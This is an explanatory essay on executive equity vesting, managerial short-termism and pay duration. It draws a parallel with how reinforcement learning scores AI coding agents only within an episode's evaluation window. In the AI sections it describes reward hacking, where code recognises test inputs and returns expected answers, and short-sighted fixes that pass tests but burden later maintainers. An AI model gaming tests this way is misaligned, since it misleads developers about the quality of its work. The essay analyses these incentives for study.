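# Equity vesting, managerial short-termism and evaluation windows for AI agents

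## How executive equity vests and how AI agents are scored

Managerial short-termism is the practice of raising a company's present results or share price by sacrificing greater long-run value. Much of the recent evidence comes from how companies pay their executives. Shares and options have been the main part of top executives' pay at listed American firms since the early 1990s, according to Colonnello, Curatola and Xia. Executives cannot sell this equity until a date the company sets, often years after they receive it. Researchers compare what firms do near that date with what they do at other times.

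Training AI agents involves a similar problem of timing. An AI agent is a software system, today usually a language model with access to tools, that carries out a task over many steps. Developers train agents by scoring their attempts at tasks. They usually score an attempt when it ends, but the resulting work, such as a change to a computer program, may stay in use for years.

### Shares, options and vesting

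An executive earns restricted shares by staying with the company for a set time. A stock option is a right to buy the company's shares at a fixed price during a stated term, so it pays off only if the share price rises above that price. Executives earn performance awards by meeting targets over more than a year. According to the pay consultancy FW Cook's *2024 Top 250 Report* (2024), 93% of the 250 largest companies in the S&P 500 index granted performance awards, 68% granted restricted shares and 48% granted options or similar rights. The proportion granting options or similar rights had fallen to 44% in FW Cook's *2025 Top 250 Report* (2025).

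Vesting is the point after which an executive may sell granted shares or exercise granted options, unless the company adds a further holding rule. Edmans, Fang and Lewellen (2016) note in *Equity Vesting and Investment* that options strictly "become exercisable" rather than vest, but they follow the usual practice of using one word for both. A grant can vest all at once (cliff vesting) or in stages (graded vesting). The accounting firm PwC suggests thinking of a graded award as a series of separate awards, each with its own cliff. Graded vesting is the norm. For restricted shares in 2024, FW Cook found equal instalments at 72% of companies and a single cliff at 15%. The full schedule ran three years at 65% of companies and four years at 30%.

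Take an invented chief executive who receives 40,000 restricted shares in March 2026, when the price is 50 dollars. The grant is worth 2 million dollars on paper. How many shares she can newly sell each March depends on the schedule:

| March of | Four equal yearly parts | All at once after four years | Four equal yearly parts, each with a two-year holding period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10,000 | 0 | 0 |
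| 2028 | 10,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 2029 | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 |
| 2030 | 10,000 | 40,000 | 10,000 |
| 2031 | 0 | 0 | 10,000 |
| 2032 | 0 | 0 | 10,000 |

Under the first schedule, she could have sold half the grant by the end of March 2028, and the value of the other half would still depend on the share price in 2029 and 2030. Under the second, the value of the whole grant depends on the share price from March 2030 onwards. If the company had instead granted 40,000 options at an exercise price of 50 dollars, she could exercise 10,000 of them in March 2027. At a share price of 60 dollars, she would gain 100,000 dollars before tax. At 45 dollars, she would gain nothing by exercising, so she would wait.

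A performance condition changes how many shares an executive receives. The company might promise her 40,000 shares if its total return to shareholders matches that of an index, more if it does better, and none if it falls below some floor. In FW Cook's 2024 sample, 90% of performance periods lasted three years. A performance condition can also make the vesting date harder to interpret, because the executive may be able to influence whether she meets it. Edmans and colleagues raise this concern about conditions tied to accounting figures, since cutting investment can raise earnings and so trigger vesting.

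The last column of the table shows a holding period, a time after vesting during which the executive must keep the shares. Some investors favour such a requirement. In a survey that the consultancy Mercer describes, the most popular answer among investors, at 31%, was three-year vesting followed by at least two years of holding. Institutional Shareholder Services, a firm that advises investors on how to vote, has since begun to view time-based awards more favourably if their vesting or holding requirements last at least five years from the grant, according to the law firm Proskauer.

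Under deferral, the company waits a fixed period before paying an executive compensation she has already earned. For example, she might earn a bonus for 2026 and receive half of it in 2029. With an unvested grant, by contrast, she still has to earn the shares by staying at the company.

### Why executives sell when equity vests

Vesting allows an executive to sell her shares but does not require her to. The textbook reason to sell is diversification. Her salary, her reputation and much of her savings already depend on one company, so a cautious executive would prefer to own other assets as well.

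That reason is incomplete, because most chief executives also hold shares that vested long ago, which they could apparently have sold at any time to reduce their risk, without waiting for the next vesting date. Edmans and colleagues answer that another constraint kept them from selling, and that vesting loosens it. Ownership guidelines require executives to hold shares worth some multiple of their salary. NASPP's *Stock Ownership Guidelines for Executives* (2025) reports that these guidelines are now standard at listed companies. Typically, only vested equity counts towards them. Suppose the executive above earns a salary of 1 million dollars and must hold six times that amount in shares. At 50 dollars a share she needs 120,000 vested shares, and she has exactly that many. In February 2027 she cannot sell any of them. In March another 10,000 vest, and she can sell 10,000 without breaking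 the rule.

The same arithmetic applies to an executive who wants to keep her votes above some threshold, because unvested shares carry no votes. It also applies if she keeps a certain holding to show confidence in the firm.

In the United States, restricted shares are normally taxed as income when they vest, whether or not the owner sells them. If 10,000 of an executive's shares vest at 50 dollars each, she has 500,000 dollars of new income but no new cash. At an illustrative tax rate of 40%, she owes 200,000 dollars and would have to sell 4,000 shares to pay it. The law lets executives choose to pay the tax at the grant date instead, but few do.

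Executives sell more equity when more of it vests. Edmans and colleagues studied 26,724 company-quarters of American data, with pay records from 2006 to 2010. They found that a one-standard-deviation increase in the equity vesting in a quarter was associated with $140,000 of additional sales by the chief executive that quarter, 16% of the average level. Their argument requires only that executives sell predictably more when more vests, not that they sell everything that vests.

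Researchers agree less about why insiders sell. Fang, Tang and Veeren (2024), in *Why Do Insiders Sell Stocks After Receiving Options?*, examined 53,293 option grants to executives, directors and other insiders. In the three months after a grant, net sales rose by the equivalent of 15% of the shares under option. The rise was larger at companies with volatile or crash-prone shares, and unusually bad returns did not follow the sales, which suggests that insiders were reducing their risk rather than trading on private information. The study looked at grants rather than vesting, but the motive to diversify should apply to both. Colonnello and colleagues, who followed top executives from 1992 to 2020, found evidence against that motive. Executives largely offset new restricted shares by selling unrestricted ones, but differences in how much they sold were barely related to their reasons to diversify.

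Diversification may therefore be a weaker explanation than the textbook suggests. For the link to short-termism, the motive matters less than the expectation of selling. Edmans and colleagues write the executive's wealth in quarter $q$ as

$$W_q = S_q + \alpha_q\left[\omega_q P_q + \sum_{s=1}^{T-q} E(\omega_{q+s}P_{q+s})\right]$$

where $S_q$ is cash salary, $\alpha_q$ the number of shares she owns, $P_q$ the share price, and $\omega_q$ the fraction she sells in that quarter. The sum covers the fractions she expects to sell later, at later prices. If she owns only the 40,000 shares of the example and expects to sell 10,000 this quarter, then $\omega_q$ is 0.25, and one extra dollar on this quarter's price is worth 10,000 dollars to her even if it disappears by the next quarter. In a quarter with no sale, the same brief rise is worth nothing. That contrast is why economists study company investment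 in the quarters when equity vests.

### How developers train an AI agent

An AI agent chooses its actions using a policy, a rule it learned in training. For an agent that runs on a language model, the policy takes in everything that has happened so far (the instructions, the agent's earlier commands and the computer's replies) and assigns a probability to each possible next action. The model's parameters, billions of adjustable numbers, determine those probabilities. Reinforcement learning adjusts the parameters so that actions that led to high rewards become more probable. A reward is a score that the training process gives to an action or a whole attempt. The training process adds up the rewards within an episode, which is one bounded run of a task.

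Rewards that come later may count for less. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, set out the usual aim of reinforcement learning, which is to choose the action at step $i$ that maximises the expected value of

$$r_i + \gamma\, r_{i+1} + \gamma^2 r_{i+2} + \dots + \gamma^{T-i} r_T$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward at step $i$, and $T$ is the last step of the episode. Training multiplies a reward by the discount factor $\gamma$, a number from 0 to 1, for each step of delay. With $\gamma$ at 0.99, a reward that comes 100 steps later counts for about 37% as much as an equal immediate reward. With $\gamma$ at 1 it counts in full, and with $\gamma$ at 0 only the immediate reward counts.

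In much recent training of language-model agents, $T$ is a far more important source of short-sightedness than $\gamma$. *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, by Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025), includes a discount factor in its formal description of the task but then maximises the undiscounted reward of the episode. *SEED* (2026) does the same. *TAPO* (2026) notes that agents on such tasks typically receive only a signal of success or failure at the end, and *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) likewise assumes a single reward when the interaction terminates. An action at the first step then shares fully in the reward for a success eighty steps later, but an effect that appears one day after the episode counts for zero, whatever the value of $\gamma$.

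The evaluation window is the period whose events can affect the score an agent receives for an action. It often runs from the action to the end of the episode, but it can be shorter or longer. A discount factor of 0 ends the window at the next reward. A trainer who waited a month after the episode before giving the reward would lengthen it by a month. Basing the reward on a forecast does not lengthen the window. In the method that Farquhar and colleagues propose, an overseer rewards each action for its expected future usefulness, and later events cannot change that rating.

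### One coding task, from the first command to the score

Golubev and colleagues trained an openly available language model with 72 billion parameters to fix bugs in Python programs. Each task gave the agent a written bug report, such as one describing a crash on dates in a certain format, along with a copy of the project in an isolated environment and tests to judge the fix. The agent searched the files, edited lines, ran commands and read the output. When it issued the command "submit", the episode ended and the tests ran. The reward was 1 if the fix passed and 0 otherwise. Attempts that went past a set number of steps received a deduction, which grew with each further step until, at the maximum length, it cancelled the reward for passing.

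Training then uses the reward to update the model. The agent makes ten attempts at the same task, and the training process measures how far each attempt's reward is from the average of the ten, divided by the standard deviation. If three attempts pass and seven fail, then, ignoring the deduction for length, the average is 0.3 and the standard deviation is about 0.46. Each passing attempt gets a value of roughly +1.5 and each failing one roughly −0.65. Training applies the same value to everything the model wrote during an attempt, adjusting the parameters to make the three successes more likely and the seven failures less likely. When all ten attempts get the same reward, the comparison contains no information and the training process drops them.

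Suppose that one of the three passing repairs reorganised the code that reads dates, so that a programmer can add another format in a few lines, while a second only inserted a special case for the format in the report. Both get +1.5. Over the next three years the project's maintainers add five more formats, and with the second repair each addition takes longer and breaks something. The extra work and breakages happen after the evaluation window, so they don't affect the model's parameters. *daVinci-Agency* (2026) similarly distinguishes coding tasks that stop at a single feature from the continuing evolution of a whole project.

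Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the designer would reject, such as by writing code that recognises the test's inputs and returns the expected answers. The special case is not necessarily reward hacking, because a designer might well accept it at the time and regret it only later.

Developers also score models to decide whether to release them. After training their agent, Golubev and colleagues tested it on separate sets of problems. On one of them, SWE-bench Verified, its success rate was 39%, up from 11% for the original model. The training reward shaped the agent's policy by changing its parameters, whereas evaluation results like these inform people, who can use them to approve a finished model or choose among several versions. Both kinds of score can still miss the same problems. Here, both came from tests on a finished repair, so neither could measure how much work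 the repair would take to maintain.

### Settling up before the consequences arrive

In March 2027 the executive can sell 10,000 shares at a price investors set before seeing how this year's research budget affects the company's products in 2030. Similarly, the AI agent earns its full reward for repairing the date code before any maintainer has to work with the repaired code. How does being paid or scored before the consequences appear affect the decisions that executives and agents make?

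An executive knows years ahead how much equity will vest and when, so she can plan for the date. Training alters an AI model after each batch of scored attempts, making some behaviour more probable whether or not the model anticipates the reward or represents it at all. Evidence about people who foresee a payment therefore needs further argument before it can be applied to AI agents.

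## Theory: why early payment favours short-term action, and what delay costs

An executive who will sell shares in March wants a high share price in March. That harms the company only if she can raise the price by doing something that makes the company worth less. In the 1980s, many academic economists thought investors wouldn't pay more for a company that had just damaged itself. Michael Jensen argued in 1986 that managers could be short-sighted when they held too little stock and earned rewards for accounting profits instead. Stein (1989), in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*, showed that managers who care about the share price can behave short-sightedly even when investors make no systematic mistakes.

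### Inflated earnings that fool nobody

Stein starts from a company's natural earnings, meaning what it would earn in a year if its manager did not shift profits between years. Part of any change in natural earnings lasts and part disappears by the next year. Neither the manager nor investors can see the two parts separately, so investors forecast future profits from the company's reported earnings.

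The manager can add an amount $b$ to this year's earnings at the price of losing $c(b)$ next year. She might spend less on looking after customers, some of whom then leave, or she might raise prices and lose market share. Investors would notice a cancelled factory, but they can't separate spending on customer loyalty from ordinary operating costs. If $n_t$ stands for natural earnings in year $t$, the company reports

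$$e_t = n_t + b_t - c(b_{t-1})$$

The first dollar the manager brings forward costs $1+r$ dollars next year, where $r$ is the discount rate on the company's shares, so it leaves the company's value unchanged. Each further dollar costs more, because she gives up the least profitable projects first and then more profitable ones.

Each year she sells a fraction $w$ of her shares at the current price $P_t$ and keeps the rest. The company pays out all its earnings as dividends. She therefore chooses $b$ to maximise

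$$e_t + wP_t + (1-w)\frac{e_{t+1}}{1+r}$$

An extra dollar of $b$ adds a dollar to this year's dividend. Investors mistake it for natural earnings and raise their forecast for every later year by $\alpha$, a number between 0 and 1 that is higher when changes in earnings tend to last. A permanent increase of $\alpha$ a year adds $\alpha/r$ to the share price. Against these gains she sets next year's loss on the shares she keeps. The two sides balance when

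$$c'(b) = \frac{1+r}{1-w}\left(1+\frac{w\alpha}{r}\right)$$

where $c'(b)$ is the cost next year of the last dollar she brings forward. If she sells nothing, the right-hand side is $1+r$ and she leaves earnings alone. With any $w$ above zero she brings some earnings forward at a loss to the company.

Investors can solve the same equation. Suppose a company has natural earnings of $100 million a year, a discount rate of 10%, an $\alpha$ of 0.25 and a manager who sells 5% of her shares each year. Bringing forward $b$ million of earnings costs the company $1.1b + 0.01b^2$ million the next year. The equation gives a $b$ of about 10. Every year the manager brings forward $10 million, and the company loses $12 million from the earnings she brought forward the year before, so it reports $98 million. Investors know this and add $2 million back to infer natural earnings of $100 million. Shareholders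 still lose about $0.9 million a year, because the company gains $10 million now but loses $12 million next year, which is worth $10.9 million today.

If she stops for one year, reported earnings fall to $88 million, because the cost of last year's inflation still comes due. Investors assume she inflated earnings as usual, so they add $2 million and conclude that natural earnings were $90 million. They lower their forecast for each later year by $2.5 million, and the company's market value drops by $25 million. For simplicity, her gains and losses are counted as though she owned the whole company. She loses $10 million in dividends and 5% of the $25 million, or $11.25 million in total. She gains 95% of next year's $12 million saving, worth about $10.4 million today. Stopping would leave her worse off, so she keeps inflating earnings.

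Everyone would do better if managers left earnings alone and investors took them at face value. But if investors trusted reported earnings, a manager could raise the share price by inflating them, so she would start inflating them again. Stein compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player's best choice leaves both worse off.

How strong the temptation is depends on $\alpha$ as well as on $w$. A young biotechnology company's current earnings contain little information about a drug it hasn't yet developed, so investors barely react to them. The temptation is stronger at a mature company, where this year's profit is a good guide to next year's. Stein suggests that $w$ could stand for the chance of a takeover at the market price, the need to issue new shares, or pay that depends on the current price, though he did not have vesting in mind when he chose it.

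### How much she has to sell

Take a decision simple enough to do without the discount rate. Cancelling a project raises the share price by $1 now and lowers it by $2 later, compared with what the price would have been otherwise. A manager sells a fraction $w$ of her shares now and the rest later. She gains from the cancellation if

$$w \times 1 > (1-w)\times 2$$

which holds when $w$ is above two thirds. At $w = 0.2$ she gains 20 cents per share she owns and loses $1.60, so she keeps the project. At $w = 0.8$ she gains 80 cents and loses 40, so she cancels it. For any gain $g$ now and loss $d$ later, the condition is

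$$w > \frac{d}{g+d}$$

The earlier example of the executive whose 40,000 shares vest in four equal yearly parts shows how $w$ can change over time. If she sells each part as it vests and owns no other shares, she sells a quarter of her remaining shares in the first March, a third in the second, half in the third and all of them in the fourth. She would cancel the project only in the final year.

New grants keep $w$ down. If the company gives her another 40,000 shares every year, she eventually has 100,000 unvested shares just before each March, of which 40,000 vest. Her $w$ is then 0.4, and she never gains from the cancellation. She would still accept any cut that costs less than 67 cents later for each dollar it adds now. If the grants stop, her $w$ rises from 0.4 to 1 over the next three years.

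The calculation treats a later dollar as equal to a present one. If she values a later dollar at 80 cents, the threshold for cancelling the project falls from 67% to about 62%.

### The case for a longer wait

The obvious remedy is to limit how many shares executives can sell early. *Paying for Long-Term Performance* (Bebchuk and Fried, 2009) proposes that an executive's shares vest as she earns them, but that she then wait, say, ten years before selling them. This would lengthen her outlook. It would also save the company money, because an executive who sells her shares quickly needs new ones to restore her incentives.

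Some reformers wanted executives to hold their shares until retirement. Bebchuk and Fried object that this would reward executives for retiring. An executive who knows the shares are overpriced could resign to sell them, and the most successful executives would be the most tempted because their holdings are worth the most. An executive planning to leave in a year would also have little reason to care about the share price in five years. A fixed calendar date avoids both problems, since she can sell on the same day whether she stays or leaves. At the time, Exxon Mobil required executives to hold half of each share grant until ten years after the grant or until retirement, whichever came later. This works like a fixed date for an executive who leaves within ten years of a grant, but one whose grant is already ten years old can still gain the right to sell those shares by retiring.

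In a 2010 summary of their proposal, Bebchuk and Fried added a yearly cap on the fraction of an executive's freely disposable equity that she may sell. In the example, this cap limits $w$ directly. It works only if she can't get around it with a hedge, a financial contract that pays her when the share price falls. Bebchuk and Fried would ban hedging and have the company keep a retired executive's shares in escrow until the release date.

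Bebchuk and Fried argue without a formal model and use ten years as an illustration. *Dynamic CEO Compensation* (Edmans, Gabaix and colleagues, 2012) derives a vesting schedule mathematically. In its model, a chief executive chooses how hard to work, how much to save privately, and whether to raise this year's return to shareholders at the expense of a later one. The cheapest contract that prevents her from shifting returns in this way keeps part of her wealth in the company's shares after she retires, for as long as a harmful act can stay hidden. If she can conceal an expense for five years, her equity has to vest over the five years after she leaves.

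In one example, a chief executive works for three years, is paid for five, and can hide a loss for one year. By hiding a loss of one percentage point until year four, she raises the return in year three by $q$ points, where $q$ is below 1 because the manipulation wastes money. Under her contract, each extra point of return in year three raises her pay by a third of a percent in each of years three, four and five, so the manipulation gains her $q$ percent of a year's pay. To cancel that gain, the contract also ties her pay in years four and five to the return in year four, at a rate of $q/2$ percent per point. The hidden loss then lowers her pay by $q/2$ percent in both years, so she has no reason to hide it. If $q$ is 0.8, each point of return in year four, the year after she leaves, changes her pay by 0.4% in both years.

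### What the wait costs

A longer wait makes pay riskier. Suppose nearly all of an executive's wealth is in shares worth $1 million today, and when she can sell them they will be worth either $1.5 million or $0.5 million with equal probability. If she has logarithmic utility, a standard way to model a cautious person, she would exchange them for about $870,000 in cash. If a longer wait widens the range to $1.8 million and $0.2 million, she would accept $600,000. The shares cost the company the same in both cases, but she values them less when the wait is longer, so the company has to grant more of them to keep her.

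Bebchuk and Fried anticipate the objection that a retired executive would bear the risk of her successor's mistakes. They reply that only about 30% of the movement in a company's share price comes from factors specific to that company, so equity always exposes executives to events they don't control. This shows that the risk is an ordinary part of equity pay, but not how much more pay an executive would demand for bearing it for another ten years.

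In the model of Edmans, Gabaix and colleagues, an executive who cares less about the future needs a larger stake in later returns to outweigh what she could gain today. The larger stake exposes her to more risk, so the company also has to pay her more.

A company also gains nothing by waiting once the consequences have appeared. Suppose an executive could hide a loss and gain $100,000. The company promises her a bonus after some delay, payable only if no hidden loss has surfaced by then. Each year of delay makes the bonus worth 5% less to her than it costs the company. For the threat of losing the bonus to deter her, its value to her multiplied by the chance of discovery must be at least $100,000. With invented chances of discovery, the company would need to promise:

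| Delay | Chance that the loss has surfaced | Value to her of each dollar the bonus costs | Bonus needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 20% | $0.95 | $526,000 |
| 3 years | 80% | $0.86 | $146,000 |
| 10 years | 95% | $0.60 | $176,000 |

Delaying the bonus from one year to three is well worth it because most losses come to light in that time. Waiting another seven years would reveal few more, while the bonus would keep losing value to the manager. The best delay therefore depends on how quickly bad decisions show, and a single delay for all industries would be too long for some and too short for others.

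Late vesting doesn't guarantee effort either. Edmans, Gabaix and colleagues describe a chief executive with $6 million in shares and $4 million in cash, deciding whether to give up a week's holiday for a project that will raise the company's value by 10%. She values the holiday at 6% of her pay, or $600,000, which is exactly what the project would add to her shares. If the share price halves, the project would add only $300,000, while the holiday would be worth $420,000, or 6% of her reduced pay. She then takes the holiday, however long her shares are locked up. Their solution is an account in which the company exchanges $1.2 million of her cash for shares when the price falls. When the price rises, the account can sell shares to reduce her risk, but she can't withdraw the proceeds early.

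### When a dismissed executive loses her unvested shares

In the models so far, the executive stays until she chooses to leave. In *Stock Option Vesting Conditions, CEO Turnover, and Myopic Investment*, Laux (2011) allows the board to dismiss her, which can reverse the effect of long vesting.

In Laux's model, a board hires a chief executive without knowing whether she suits the job. She divides one dollar between a short-term project and a more profitable long-term one. If the first period goes badly, the board concludes that she is probably unsuitable and replaces her. All her options vest at the end of the second period, so she loses them if she is dismissed. She therefore has to succeed in both the short run and the long run to be paid.

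Suppose that a suitable executive's chance of success in each period is 20% plus 30 percentage points for each dollar she puts into that period's project. If she splits one dollar equally between the two projects, she has a 35% chance in each period and a 12.3% chance of succeeding in both. If she puts 80 cents into the long-term project, her chance is 26% in the short term and 44% in the long term, but her chance of succeeding in both falls to 11.4%, so she prefers the equal split. Suppose also that success is worth 10% more in the long run than in the short run, that half of new executives suit the job and that replacing one costs almost nothing. Under Laux's formula, shareholders then do best when about 80 cents goes to the long-term project. They still want some short-term investment because early results help the board judge her.

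Laux proposes letting some options vest early but forbidding their sale until the long-term results are known. If the board dismisses the manager, she keeps those options, and their value depends on how the long-term project turns out under her successor. With the numbers above, early vesting of one sixth of the options would lead her to choose the 80 cents. A cash severance payment would also reduce her fear of dismissal, but it would give her no stake in the long-term project.

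The board would still choose less than that sixth, because options that survive dismissal also reward an executive who is dismissed for making no effort. The company then has to grant more options in total to motivate her to work. Laux concludes that a board acting entirely in shareholders' interests will accept some excess short-term investment because removing all of it costs too much.

The result depends on forfeiture and on a real threat of dismissal. Forfeiture is common. David Yermack's study of 179 departures, which Laux cites, found that executives generally lost their unvested options and shares unless they had reached a minimum retirement age. The threat of dismissal varies more. Long vesting works as its supporters expect for a long-established chief executive whom the board won't remove, but a recent outside hire has good reason to worry about her first results. In Laux's model,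 then, vesting and holding periods have different effects, although Institutional Shareholder Services counts both towards its five-year standard.

### The last years in office

In *CEO Horizon, Optimal Pay Duration, and the Escalation of Short-Termism*, Marinovic and Varas (2019) model why an executive manipulates results more as she nears retirement. Linking her pay to a given year's results encourages effort that year and discourages her from raising earlier results at that year's expense, but it also tempts her to manipulate that year's results. Early in her tenure, the company can offset this temptation by also linking her pay to results in many later years of the job. Near the end, it would have to link her pay to results after she retires, which exposes her to risk when she no longer has any effort to contribute. The cheapest contract therefore includes some pay of this kind, but not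 enough to stop all manipulation.

Edmans, Gabaix and colleagues instead look for contracts that prevent manipulation completely. They argue that the damage from manipulation grows with the size of the company, while the cost of preventing it grows only with the executive's pay, which is tiny relative to the company. That argument is persuasive for a scheme that could sink a large bank, but weaker for routine decisions, such as postponing a marketing campaign, where the damage may be smaller than the extra pay needed to prevent it. Marinovic and Varas add that a contract which tolerates some manipulation can draw more effort from the executive.

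The two models also lead to different advice on whether shares should vest sooner after good performance. Marinovic and Varas find that earlier vesting helps, because the company can then adjust long-term incentives without disturbing short-term ones. Edmans, Gabaix and colleagues warn that an executive could inflate the share price to trigger vesting and then sell the shares.

### Predictions that data can test

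Applied to vesting, Stein's model implies that executives will sacrifice more long-term value when they expect to sell a larger fraction of their shares, especially at companies whose current earnings strongly affect investors' forecasts. Laux expects long vesting to work worse for new chief executives than for secure ones. Marinovic and Varas expect more manipulation near retirement. Gopalan, Milbourn and colleagues predict in *The Optimal Duration of Executive Compensation* (2011) that companies whose shares are more mispriced will choose pay that vests sooner. If they are right, comparisons between companies with short and long vesting will partly reflect why each company chose its schedule.

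None of these models gives a reliable estimate of how large the effects are, and Stein warned that the effects would be hard to measure. Managers gain most from cutting what investors can't see, and researchers mostly rely on the same accounts as investors. A study that finds no change in spending on factories could miss a large cut in customer service.

Share prices are also hard to interpret. They tend to rise when companies announce new investment, which Jensen took as evidence that managers had no reason to underinvest. Stein replied that short-sighted managers would produce the same pattern. If they approve only projects that return 30%, when 10% would be enough, every project they announce is unusually good news.

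Even when researchers can see that a company has cut investment, the reason may not be short-termism. Aghamolla, Fang and Fu (2026), in *The Signaling Role of Seemingly Myopic Investment Behavior*, model managers who know whether a fall in their company's value will last. Those who know the fall is temporary cut investment to raise earnings and show investors that the company is sound. The cut sacrifices profitable projects, but it gives investors accurate information, unlike in Stein's model, where they learn nothing from it.

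In their study of equity vesting and investment, Edmans and colleagues list two further possibilities. Executives may habitually invest too much, in which case concern for the share price would lead them to drop projects that weren't worth pursuing. Or boards may schedule vesting for periods when they expect fewer good opportunities, though they would have to forecast those opportunities to within a quarter, several years in advance. Excessive investment is harder to rule out, because company accounts don't show what abandoned projects would have earned.

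## What executives say, and how long their pay runs

People who abandon a project may have a good idea of what it would have earned. *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting* (Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal, 2005) asked American financial executives what they would give up to report the profits investors expected. Two of the results, 80% and 78%, are easy to confuse because they are so close, but they are answers to different questions.

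Graham and colleagues emailed the survey to 3,174 members of an association of financial executives, and 267 replied. Another 134 filled in a paper version at a New York conference in November 2003. The overall response rate was 10.4%. Most respondents were chief financial officers, and the rest held posts such as treasurer or controller. The main results cover 312 listed companies, which were larger and more profitable than listed companies in general. The researchers also interviewed 20 senior executives.

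### Cutting spending, smoothing earnings and turning down a project

The 80% figure comes from a question about a hypothetical quarter that is about to end with earnings below the company's target. Respondents considered nine steps that accounting rules allow and indicated which ones their company "might" take. Of these respondents, 79.9% agreed that it might cut discretionary spending, such as research, advertising or maintenance. The wording of this option didn't include any loss of long-run value, and a company can cut a wasteful advertising budget without harming itself. A smaller share, 55.3%, agreed that their company might delay a new project "even if this entails a small sacrifice in value". Only 7.9% said their company might change its accounting assumptions.

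The 78% figure comes from a question about smoothing earnings, not meeting a target. The question was how large "a sacrifice in value" the company would make to avoid a "bumpy earnings path". Of the respondents, 52% answered small, 24% moderate, 2% large and 22% none. Asking "how large" implies some sacrifice, which may have raised the 78% figure.

A more precise question described a company whose capital costs 12% a year and which can start a project returning 16%, with the same risk as the rest of its business. The project would lower this quarter's earnings by ten cents a share. Analysts expect earnings of $1.90. Executives gave the probability that their company would go ahead in four situations:

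| Earnings per share without the project | Earnings per share with it | Average probability of going ahead | Respondents certain to go ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | $1.90 | 80% | 45% |
| $1.90 | $1.80 | 59% | 18% |
| $1.80 | $1.70 | 55% | 17% |
| $1.40 | $1.30 | 52% | 19% |

The project is equally good in every row, so the fall from 80% to 59% must come from its effect on reported earnings. The 59% is the average probability executives gave of taking the project, not the share who would take it. Only 10% of respondents put the probability at zero.

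The bottom row surprised Graham and colleagues. They expected more executives to go ahead, because a company already fifty cents short will miss the forecast either way. The executives' answers fit Stein's model better than the idea that they care only about reaching the forecast, because investors in that model react to every dollar of reported earnings and there is no target.

### Why executives want to meet the target

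Asked why companies try to meet earnings targets, 86.3% of survey respondents agreed that it builds credibility with investors, 82.2% that it supports the share price, and 77.4% that it helps the management team's reputation. Only 40.1% agreed that it helps employees earn bonuses, while 30.3% disagreed. Executives explained in interviews that companies often set internal bonus targets above analysts' forecasts, so meeting a forecast may not earn anyone a bonus. One was more worried about dismissal: "I miss the target, I'm out of a job."

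The survey supports the assumption that managers care about the current share price. But its list of nine possible reasons did not include the executive's own plans to sell shares, so it can't show whether vesting is one of the reasons they care.

In the interviews, executives also described the trap in Stein's model. They said investors assume that a well-run company can always find another cent or two of earnings, so they take a small miss as a sign of hidden trouble. One executive compared this to seeing one cockroach and assuming hundreds more are behind the walls. Fifteen of the 20 said that every company would or should take steps such as deferring maintenance to deliver earnings, as long as the rules allow them and the sacrifice isn't too large. Many executives saw this as the lesser evil because they expected investors to react so severely to a miss.

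The survey gives less support to Stein's prediction that the temptation is weaker at companies such as young biotechnology firms. Among respondents at technology companies, a group that included biotechnology, 7.7% would sacrifice nothing for smoother earnings, compared with 23.8% elsewhere. This is weak evidence against the prediction, because only about 40 technology companies took part and many of them may have been software companies with steady profits.

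### How far to trust the answers

Graham and colleagues suggest that their figures may be a lower bound, because executives don't like to admit that they destroy value. But the figures could also be too high. Executives who said their company "might" cut spending would not necessarily do it, and some may have repeated what they learned in business school. The researchers found no important differences between early and late replies, or between anonymous and named ones. That is reassuring, but it doesn't show how the roughly 90% who never replied would have answered.

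The gap between 79.9% and 7.9% may also partly reflect the survey's timing. In 2003, soon after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, executives may have found it easier to admit to cutting research than to adjusting the accounts.

Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal, in *Value Destruction and Financial Reporting Decisions*, went further, calling the legal destruction of shareholder value "pervasive" and claiming that companies lose more value by chasing earnings targets than investors lost in the big fraud cases. But answers such as "small" and "moderate" are too vague to compare with fraud losses. They show that many executives consider it normal to sacrifice value for earnings targets, but not how often companies do so or how much value they lose.

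### Directors and investors disagree about longer incentives

Boards decide how long a chief executive's pay runs, usually after consulting large shareholders. For *CEO compensation* (2023), Edmans, Gosling and Jenter surveyed both groups in the United Kingdom in late 2020. They received answers from 203 non-executive directors (a 15.5% response rate) and 159 institutional investors (28.6%).

The survey asked, "What would happen if you made the CEO's incentives more long-term?" Among investors, 78% expected the CEO to make better decisions, compared with 22% of directors. The survey also listed three possible drawbacks: the incentives would lose their effect, the company would have to pay too much extra, or it would struggle to attract and keep the CEO it wanted. At most 6% of investors agreed with each drawback, while 63% of directors agreed with at least one. One investor called it ridiculous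 that industries with product cycles of five to fifteen years had incentive schemes of one to three years. Directors said that incentives were already long enough, or that shareholders themselves were too short-sighted to accept longer ones.

Both groups were predicting someone else's behaviour. Directors know the chief executive better, but they have their own contract to defend. Investors don't have to find a replacement if the chief executive leaves. The disagreement resembles the theory's trade-off between better decisions and more expensive pay.

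Besides that trade-off, outside constraints affect how boards set pay. Seventy-two percent of directors told Edmans and colleagues that such constraints had forced them to offer an inferior pay structure. When deciding how to split pay between fixed and variable parts, 60% considered the expectations of investors or the firms that advise them, and 49% considered the split at similar companies. One director explained the usual split by saying, "This is what everyone else does."

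Directors ranked personal reputation and intrinsic motivation above money as motivators for chief executives, and fewer than 20% considered fear of dismissal important. If they are right, Laux's warning about long vesting applies to fewer companies than his model might suggest. But directors may not be the best judges of how much chief executives fear dismissal, because directors are the ones who can dismiss them.

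### Measuring how long pay runs

An investor who wants longer incentives and a director who thinks they are long enough may be using different standards of "long". Gopalan, Milbourn and colleagues (2014), in *Duration of Executive Compensation*, proposed a common measure, the average time until the parts of an executive's pay vest, weighted by their value. They adapted it from the bond market, where investors calculate a similar average for the payments they will receive. For one year's pay,

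$$D = \frac{\sum_i V_i t_i}{S + B + \sum_i V_i}$$

where $S$ is salary, $B$ is the bonus, $V_i$ is the value of each part of the year's share and option grants, and $t_i$ is the number of years until that part vests. Salary and bonus appear only in the denominator because the executive has no wait for them.

Suppose the executive from the earlier examples receives a salary of $1 million, a bonus of $1 million and 40,000 shares worth $2 million. A quarter of the shares, worth $0.5 million, vests after each of the next four years. Her pay duration is

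$$D = \frac{0.5 \times (1+2+3+4)}{1+1+2} = 1.25 \text{ years}$$

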